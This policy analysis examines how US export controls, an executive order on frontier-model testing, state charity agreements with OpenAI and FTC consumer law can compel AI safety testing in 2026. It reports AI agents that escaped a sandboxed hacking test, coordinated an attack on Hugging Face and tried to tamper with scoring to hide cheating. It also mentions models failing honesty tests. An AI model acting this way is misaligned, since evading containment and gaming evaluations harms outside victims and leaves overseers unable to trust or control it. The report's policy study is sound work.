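Legion LegalTech, a startup that makes software for drafting and managing lawsuits, challenged the order on June 23 in a federal court in Washington. Legion had built parts of its product on Fable and employed developers working from Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion lost access when the restrictions began and blamed the government, because Anthropic had obeyed only "under threat of enforcement consequences".

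Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a model on a remote server. It also raised the exemption for informational materials. These are largely the weak points in the government's case, so a ruling would have been useful to other developers.

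Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), which Legion's lawyers published on July 31. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, and the department can make the same arguments against another developer.

The next challenge could end the same way. An order like this does most of its damage in the first few days, and the department can withdraw it before a judge rules. The developer also has good reason to negotiate, since it risks criminal penalties if it disobeys and loses customers while it waits. So an order that a court would eventually strike down can still keep a model offline for weeks.

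### How far the order reached

The June order showed that officials can, in practice, use existing law to hold back a frontier model because of what it can do, and not only to punish fraud or keep technology from foreigners. Officials were worried about a dangerous ability, and within hours the developer had withdrawn the model from everyone. No fraud suit or privacy order had come close to having that effect.

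The order was an unusually strong form of compulsion. Anthropic complied the same evening even though it thought the order was a mistake. The threat may also outlast the case. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The letter also came before any known harm, but three days after release. The two provisions do not require officials to wait for a release. If officials had known about the jailbreak on June 8, Lutnick could have sent the same letter then, and Anthropic would probably have postponed the launch. The practical obstacle is learning of the danger in time. Here the warning came from Amazon, and neither provision requires a developer to run tests or report the results.

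The order set no testing standard either. Lutnick did not say what Fable had to withstand before it could return, so other developers could not use the letter to check their own models. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. Officials presumably did not intend to block every release, but they published no rule for which jailbreaks would justify a recall.

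The order's biggest weakness is that it legally applied only to foreigners. It kept Fable from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. A developer that checked every customer's passport or residence papers before opening an account could obey the same order by blocking foreign users, and an American planning a cyberattack could still use the model. After June, developers have a strong commercial reason to build such checks, so a second order might achieve less than the first.

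Just Security notes that the department can also use is-informed letters to require licences for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. That might be a more natural basis for acting against a model that helps people make pathogens than a rule about military intelligence would be. But it would still control exports, so it would not cover an American terrorist at home. Foreign access also has little to do with the danger that a model will act against its own developer.

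The order had a limited and rather arbitrary effect inside Anthropic. It barred the company's foreign employees from Mythos until June 26 and from Fable until June 30, which could have slowed research because the company relies on foreign talent. A longer order might seriously disrupt a developer's work on both capabilities and safety. But the order did not restrict training, and it allowed Anthropic's American researchers to keep using the suspended models to help build the next ones.

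## Whether voluntary testing has become compulsory in practice

The June export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models but did not require it to test anything. The federal government tests frontier models under separate, voluntary agreements with developers. Since that summer, however, developers have delayed at least one launch, and reportedly paused a line of research, because officials asked them to. Critics call this de facto licensing because developers wait for government approval before release although no law requires it.

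### How the government tests a model

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the Trump administration later renegotiated them to fit its priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

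Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release and sometimes afterwards. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With its safeguards intact, the model might refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators would learn little about what someone who got past those safeguards could do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

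CAISI mainly looks for abilities that threaten national security. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it told staff to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

If a test finds a problem, the developer decides what to do about it. NIST describes the agreements as a source of "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no power to order a fix or delay a launch. But CAISI belongs to the same department that controls exports, and the head of the export bureau pointed to CAISI when asked about the analysis behind the June order. A voluntary test could therefore supply the evidence for a compulsory order, which gives developers a reason to fix whatever CAISI finds but also to show it less next time.

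### The June 2 order

By spring 2026, officials wanted a say in who could use a model. Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own, with 50 organisations so they could repair their software. The White House opposed a plan to share it with 70 more, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It cited national security, but it also raised a customer's concern unrelated to safety, that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

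President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a procedure for what it calls "covered frontier models":

1. The government develops classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.
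3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* describes as longer than an entire product cycle.

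The order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined until officials set the threshold. Because the tests are classified, a developer might not be able to tell in advance whether its next model will be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria are too narrow, the review is too short or a major developer declines to take part. Companies that take part may get closer help with security but also face more probing questions about their training data and safety tests.

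The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. About a week after the signing, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* covered a White House directive curbing CAISI. CAISI had been telling the public about models' capabilities, so outsiders will probably learn less now that the NSA has the leading role.

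The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite that section as the legal basis for a compulsory licence, but they can still use other laws, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers. Companies can't enforce the order in court.

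Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. The conduct contradicted the impression the disclaimer gave, but not its legal text, because the department relied on export law.

### From GPT-5.6 to a secret framework

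OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, two weeks after the export-control order, but only for a small group of partners. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had asked for a limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the federal government had vetted them. OpenAI said only, in an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it had told the government which partners were participating.

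On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The request had therefore kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for at least 12 days. OpenAI had roughly followed the sequence in the June 2 order, giving access first to officials, then to partners, then to everyone else. But the order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, so OpenAI was waiting for approval under a procedure the government had not finished writing.

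On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official described tests of hacking ability but not how the government would score them or report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). White House staff discussed the framework with industry the next day. They planned to show it only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The participating companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

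The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable before launch, could lose early access to American models.

Officials can reasonably keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, and a hostile government could learn what worries American agencies. But those reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. A developer outside the group can't find out how long a review takes, who decides or whether it can appeal.

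VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". In October, Trump had announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees agencies including the NSA. According to VandeHei, the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced that choice.

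If that is accurate, it is the best evidence that government approval has become a condition of release in practice. But VandeHei names none of the models. "Pulled back" might refer partly to Fable and Mythos, whose withdrawal is already public, and "rejected" could mean anything from a ban to a request for changes that the developer accepted.

### What the tests leave out

The order's threshold depends entirely on cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall below it. CAISI might still test that model under its own agreement with the developer.

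Loss of control fits even less well. Hacking tests are relevant because a model that escaped from its developer's servers would probably need to break through some computer security. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model would use the skill without instructions. To find that out, evaluators need different tests, such as giving a model an ordinary task along with an opportunity to cheat, or checking whether it behaves differently when there are signs of a test. They would also need to test the version the developer plans to use, since removing a model's safeguards can change how it behaves.

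The August announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A hacking test could have shown in advance that the tools were capable of this. It was more alarming that they had done it without permission, and a test of hacking ability is little help in predicting whether a tool will do that.

Government testing has sometimes been broader. When American and British evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they also measured its ability to develop software and AI systems, which matters if models begin to build their own successors. The Congressional Research Service says federal policy has since moved from AI safety towards security against attackers. The AI Now Institute says that, judging from press leaks, the new framework doesn't seem to address many of the core safety concerns.

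Three days after the June 2 order, Trump signed a more relevant memorandum. It tells national-security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This could lead to useful tests of how models behave. But the memorandum applies only to systems the agencies use, so a developer could still release a model that failed their standard.

Loss of control can also happen before any release. The order's early-access period may begin only 30 days before partners receive a model, by which time the developer's staff may have been using it for months. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, and CAISI has tested unreleased models, but the developer chooses when to hand a model over.

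### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's reported request about cryptography went much further into companies' internal work. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break cryptography, which protects messages, payments and passwords. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

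VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company agreed. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said all three had paused. They said Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not announce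 a pause.

That statement is weak evidence against a pause, because the companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose. But they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which would be an odd view to endorse if they were happy to stop. Anthropic had also recently published papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject, so any pause either allowed some publications or began after that work was done. The Reuters sources gave separate dates for two companies, so at least some research probably stopped.

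If so, a request limited research inside a company before there was a product to withdraw or a victim to compensate, which the legal actions against AI companies had not done. The danger was also large enough to count as catastrophic, since banks, hospitals and governments all depend on encryption.

The companies had unusual reasons to cooperate, however. Altman said in a podcast broadcast on December 6 that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to make decisions about it. The NSA has also long broken codes itself, and none of the three companies makes much of its money from code-breaking. A developer would lose far more by stopping research that would make its next model better at everything, and officials couldn't expect it to agree as easily.

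The NSA may already doubt that requests are enough. Geo News reports that the agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

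A pause also restrains only the companies that agree to it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign developers to continue the same research, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One source told Reuters that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

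| Request or order, 2026 | Form | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Don't give 70 more organisations Mythos Preview | Objection | Anthropic did not say at first whether it would challenge this |
| Fix or withdraw Fable | Request, on the administration's account | Anthropic refused |
| Keep foreigners off Fable and Mythos | Export-control order | Anthropic suspended both for everyone |
| Begin GPT-5.6 with a limited preview | Request | OpenAI complied |
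| Pause cryptography research | Request | Three companies complied, according to Reuters' sources |

The phrase "de facto licensing" implies both that developers must let the government test their models and that they must wait for its approval before release. There is much better evidence for the second claim.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, almost two years before the export order, so fear of that order can't have been their reason. Testing also benefits them, including through help from government experts who know about classified threats. Leading developers may take part because testing is little trouble for them. No leading developer is publicly known to have refused since June, so nobody outside the government can say what would happen to one that did.

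Waiting for approval is different, because OpenAI plainly wanted to launch sooner. It had also just seen Anthropic receive a compulsory order after, by the administration's account, turning down a request. The Center for American Progress argues that this episode now works as an implicit threat against every developer. That OpenAI waited because of this threat is an inference, and the company might have agreed to a staged launch anyway, as Anthropic had chosen one for Mythos. But the only publicly known refusal led to a compulsory order, and OpenAI, the next developer to receive a request, complied.

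The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and the June 2 order includes a disclaimer to that effect. The disclaimer settles whether testing is legally required, but not whether it is compulsory in practice, because de facto licensing has no legal requirement behind it. A refusal without consequences would be much better evidence. If a developer withheld early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, or launched it despite an objection, and officials didn't restrict the model or cancel the company's contracts, the system would look voluntary in practice too. The model would have to be one that officials cared about, since they have no reason to punish a developer over a weak one.

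Publishing the framework would also help, especially if it included a promise that companies could withdraw without penalty. Developers might still doubt that promise, because the Commerce Department could send them a letter anyway.

For the leading American developers, waiting for approval looked like a practical requirement in the summer of 2026, at least for models with strong hacking abilities. The evidence on whether it still was by December comes largely from VandeHei's brief account of rejected models. Either way, it falls well short of an ordinary licensing system, which has published criteria and an appeals process and applies to every company. Without published rules, the Center for American Progress warns, a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. That would be unfair to the first company and could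 put the more dangerous model on the market.

The pressure also depends on how much a developer could lose by refusing officials' requests. A company that could screen out foreign users and did little federal work would have less to lose.

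## Whether state attorneys general and the FTC can reach safety inside a company

State officials have leverage over OpenAI because it began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and the law limits the terms on which a charity can transfer its business to investors. This leverage doesn't depend on OpenAI's foreign customers or federal contracts. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to oppose the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, on the condition that OpenAI accept safety terms.

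### What OpenAI promised

Under a plan announced in December 2024, OpenAI's commercial arm would have become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would have lost control of it. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in 2025 after pressure from the two attorneys general. Their September letter about its charitable mission also warned that the restructuring "is subject to review", according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*

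Charity law gave them this authority. An attorney general supervises a charity on behalf of the people it is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed its agreement with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware announced very similar terms the next day. Five paragraphs of the California agreement matter most for safety.

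- Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its oversight covers the development of models as well as their release.
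- Paragraph 10 says the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and sees the same information as its directors.
- Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models". It can do this even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to this authority.
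- Paragraph 18 makes senior company executives available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations.

As written, these terms go further than the orders in fraud, privacy and child-safety cases. They cover any danger, including a model that acts against its developer's wishes, and they apply before release. OpenAI also can't withdraw from the agreement without California's consent.

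OpenAI's directors have the power to stop a model, while the agreement gives the attorney general quarterly meetings and notices but no veto. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain corporate changes, such as a change of control or moving its headquarters out of California, but not before releasing a model. The attorney general can hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review those corporate changes. OpenAI could therefore finish testing a model and release it between two meetings without breaking the agreement.

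### If the committee approved a dangerous model

Suppose the committee approved a model despite warnings from OpenAI's own staff that it could help someone make a pathogen. California could take a dispute about the agreement to a San Francisco court, but the agreement only requires that the committee have the power to halt a release, not that it use that power wisely.

California would probably have to argue that the directors had breached their duty to the charity, for example by approving the model to please investors. Paragraph 8 would help because it makes profit an improper reason for a safety decision. The state would still need to prove the directors' actual reason, and courts usually defer to directors who make honest, informed decisions, even bad ones.

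Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, calls the result a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but doubts that the committee will use its powers well. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring was completed. The group thinks part-time directors can't oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff of their own. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed.

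Not For Private Gain wanted the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons when it makes each important decision. The California agreement does not require these records, which would take little effort to keep and would be valuable because the state's case might depend on them. A September 2024 document sets out more of the committee's powers, but OpenAI had not published it when the group wrote its statement.

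### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

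Paragraph 11 allows the committee to make this kind of decision. But CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes it as OpenAI's own choice, which leaves open whether the committee ordered it or managers decided first. The committee is not publicly known to have used its power to halt a release.

The committee's power to reject a model could still have mattered, because managers who expect a rejection have a reason to withdraw the model themselves. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution that month. Several states were investigating it, and the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links the decision to a wider push within the industry to slow down. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is therefore good evidence that it will sometimes hold back a model that fails its tests, but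 weak evidence that the agreements made it do so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The committee's power to halt a release would not, by itself, have prevented the incident that led to most of the state investigations. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out of the test environment and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

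Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and more than 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 separate attacker actions in its interim report. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and neither the committee nor the attorney general could have stopped an attack that the company had not noticed.

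OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that the agents had mainly been trying to tamper with the test's automated scoring so that it wouldn't detect their cheating. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face, which excluded the agents' earlier efforts to escape. It did not give them access to the unreleased model that was largely responsible, and it had failed to keep about 10% of the logs.

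Kahn concludes that the country needs an AI regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. State attorneys general already have part of that power, because they can issue subpoenas when they suspect a violation of consumer law.

### What the states demanded

Fifteen attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), wrote to OpenAI on August 3. They said OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes, but did not name a specific one. They also warned of "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm", which is close to what a judge would look for before granting an injunction.

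The letter told OpenAI to preserve documents and not to punish whistleblowers. It also asked the company to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. This request concerned work inside the company before any release, but it was not an order, and OpenAI could refuse without breaking any law.

The request could also have made OpenAI's models less safe, because a developer that stops testing for hacking ability knows less about what its next model can do. Conditions on how OpenAI runs the tests, such as stronger isolation and constant monitoring, would have addressed the July failure without losing that information. The attorneys general allowed for such conditions by letting the tests resume once OpenAI could show they were under control.

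Alabama went further on August 24, when the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The 16 requests in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) go well beyond what a customer might have seen. They cover the safety measures around the July test, other break-ins by OpenAI's models, and the policies meant to keep evaluations safe. Alabama also requested the name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing, along with the related documents.

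OpenAI must add to its answers when relevant new material appears, so the subpoena could also reveal later incidents. It might uncover far more than METR and Redwood Research could see. But it can't recover logs that no longer exist, and, like any subpoena, it doesn't require new tests.

California opened its own investigation in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been involved "since the start" and that he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He announced a subpoena on October 1, and Law360 describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models.

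Bonta also said that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "during model testing and development", as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. If a court accepted that view, existing law would cover a model that no customer had used. OpenAI had by then notified 100 outside organisations about harmful or unauthorised activity by its models, so California can ask about many possible victims besides Hugging Face.

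Montana signed the August letter, so it relied on the same general reference to consumer and privacy law. Florida, another signatory, used its existing consumer suit to ask a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. No order or settlement over the Hugging Face attack was publicly known by early December. Another group of attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, but for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

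### The FTC's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission began an investigation earlier in 2026. It covered the developers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as METR, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. The agency's October subpoenas to the developers focused on possible consumer protection violations, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

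On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, warned that the investigation could lead to changes in the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The warning suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought an order to make such changes was possible. It does not show that Anthropic expected one, because companies selling shares list many risks that never materialise.

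### When skipping a safety test is unfair

The FTC can act against a practice as "unfair" even if the company has told no lies. It must show three things:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

Suppose a developer is about to sell a model that is very good at hacking. The developer's earlier models have broken out of test environments, but it decides not to check whether the new one will too, because checking would delay the launch by a month.

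The second condition is the easiest to meet. Customers can't inspect the model themselves, and a patient whose hospital loses its records to a rogue agent may never have heard of the developer.

The third part of the unfairness test, which weighs the injury against the benefits, depends on which practice the FTC calls unfair. If the practice is launching without the safety test, the only benefits are access a month earlier and the money saved by not testing. If the FTC wants to keep the model off the market, the developer can point to everything useful the model would do. The unfairness test is therefore a much better basis for ordering a safety test than for limiting what a model can do.

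The first condition is harder to meet. The word "likely" lets the FTC act before an injury, and the developer's record of escapes would be strong evidence. But, as with private injunctions, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people may not count as likely, even though the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. The FTC could argue that the size of the harm makes up for the low probability. A judge might disagree, particularly since the FTC reversed itself in the Rytr case and rejected a ban based on how customers might misuse a product.

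The injury must also be to consumers. The most visible victim in July was a company, and OpenAI was running an internal test rather than selling anything. The FTC would need to show that people who used Hugging Face or the other affected services were harmed or were likely to be. Alabama has subpoenaed documents showing all losses anyone suffered, which could help it address a similar problem in its own case.

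A broken promise would be easier to prove. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour and then skips the tests, the FTC can call the statement deceptive. Around the start of October, OpenAI and other developers accepted a White House framework that included independent audits. Duball describes the framework as nonbinding, but a company that advertised its compliance and then refused the audits could face a deception claim. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, a violation will be hard to prove.

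### Orders that require future tests

If the FTC proves a violation or a company settles, the resulting order can control what the company does next. The main precedent is the FTC's data security settlements, which included outside audits.

The case most like a failure to test a frontier model is the FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The FTC accused the company of unfairly using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. It alleged, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to test similar systems before using them.

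The FTC has used existing consumer law to require Rite Aid to test AI systems before using them. But Rite Aid used the technology rather than developing it, its customers had already been harmed, and the tests covered errors that stores could measure. There is much less agreement on how to test whether a model will deceive its evaluators.

The FTC has also made companies delete models, so its remedies go beyond fines. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos after the FTC accused it of misleading users about how it used the photos. However, the alleged wrong was how Everalbum obtained and used the photos. If a developer trained a model on lawful data but tested it badly, a judge might see new testing as the natural remedy and deletion as excessive.

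Any order would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out as too vague to enforce an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data security programme. An order to test models "adequately" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would do better to name the tests, say when the company must run them and require an outside auditor to see the results. It would also need a way to update the list, since tests for one generation of models may be of little use for the next.

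A settlement would make this easier because the company would agree to the details in advance. The company would also have a strong reason to comply. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek large penalties if the company breaks an order, and these orders often last 20 years.

The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction when it believes a company "is about to violate" consumer law. In principle, it could seek an order requiring a test before a launch rather than after an accident. It would still have to persuade a judge that launching without the test was unfair, and it would need to learn about the planned launch in time.

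### The "awkward tool" objection

The "awkward tool" objection is based on the FTC's lack of experience with dangers such as weapons development, as LawAI notes. The agency's staff know about advertising and data breaches. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and access to classified information, which other parts of the government have. A public lawsuit might also reveal details that help an attacker.

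The objection is strongest for weapons. An FTC order could leave the technical judgment to outside experts, as the data security settlements did, but someone would still have to decide what result was acceptable. In data security, the agency could compare a company with competitors that protected their customers better. But frontier developers may all share the same weakness, so following standard practice might not be enough.

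The objection is weaker for AI agents that escape and break into other people's computers. When a company harms outsiders by controlling a computer system carelessly, the case is close to the FTC's existing data security work, even if the company's own software carries out the break-in.

The FTC now has closer links to national security officials too. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Curi reports that Ferguson thinks companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. These links could give the agency better technical advice, but they could also make its choice of targets more political. Anthropic raised that risk when it warned investors of disproportionate government scrutiny.

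### Which developers could be made to test

The table compares what each kind of law could do to different developers.

| Developer | Charity law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attorneys general can sue if directors put profit before safety | A settlement over the July incident could require tests |
| Another company whose models have already caused harm | No, unless a charity controls it | Probably, through a settlement or order |
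| A company that broke a public promise to test | No, unless a charity controls it | Probably, but it might only have to correct the claim |
| A company with no promises or known incidents | No, unless a charity controls it | Only if an agency can prove that injury is likely |
| A company that keeps a dangerous model for internal use | No, unless a charity controls it | Uncertain until the model harms outsiders |

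OpenAI is the most exposed because both kinds of law apply to it. The agreements already let its nonprofit demand a test or stop a release, and the July incident gives states and the FTC a reason to seek a settlement that requires such tests. California is best placed to seek one, since it has an open investigation and regular access to OpenAI's executives. It could ask for written committee decisions and advance notice of releases, which the 2025 agreement lacks.

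For ordinary companies, consumer law can probably require future testing after a serious incident or a broken promise. This could prevent a catastrophe if a smaller failure comes first, as one did at OpenAI. It is much less useful against a new developer with a clean record, even if it is about to release the most dangerous model yet.

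## Whether any lever limits how capable a model becomes

Consumer law is weakest against a company that builds a dangerous model and keeps it for its own staff. Most other levers have the same gap, because they apply when a company sells, exports or publishes a model, and by then the model has its abilities. A capability limit would have to apply earlier, when the developer decides how large a training run to start.

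### Dangers that come before release

A restriction on a model can block its release, the developer's own use of it, or the training of later versions. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) draws this distinction for waiting periods, but it applies to any restriction.

Blocking a release stops customers from misusing the model, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing it. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights from the developer's servers could run the model without safeguards, even if the developer never sold it.

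A release ban also does not prevent loss of control during testing. The model largely responsible for the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so a ban on selling it would not have stopped the attack. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had seen models escaping their sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, in late May and let the evaluation run. Constantin adds that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed.

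Even a ban on internal use might not have prevented the attack. Under annawang's proposal, staff could use a new model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer filed a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. That would delay the model's use in building its successor. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test that the proposal would have allowed.

Existing law has sometimes affected training. European privacy orders have suspended it, and the FTC has made companies delete models, but those cases were about how companies had obtained or used data. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the White House accord of September 2026 also covers companies' internal controls, but it is voluntary.

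### How chip export controls work

Existing law comes closest to limiting capability through its rules on hardware. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so limiting a developer's access to chips also roughly limits how capable its models can become. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical goods that few companies can make. The Commerce Department has said openly that it wants to limit China's ability to "further develop AI", according to LawAI.

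The controls have four main parts.

- Exporters need a licence to send China chips above a set level of performance. The rule also covers many chips from foreign factories that use American technology, including those that Nvidia designs in California and has a Taiwanese company manufacture.
- Exporters need a licence for the machines and materials that Chinese factories would use to make substitutes.
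- The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can't receive certain goods without a licence. In December 2022 it added several major Chinese developers of AI chips.
- Americans need a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China, even if they ship nothing themselves.

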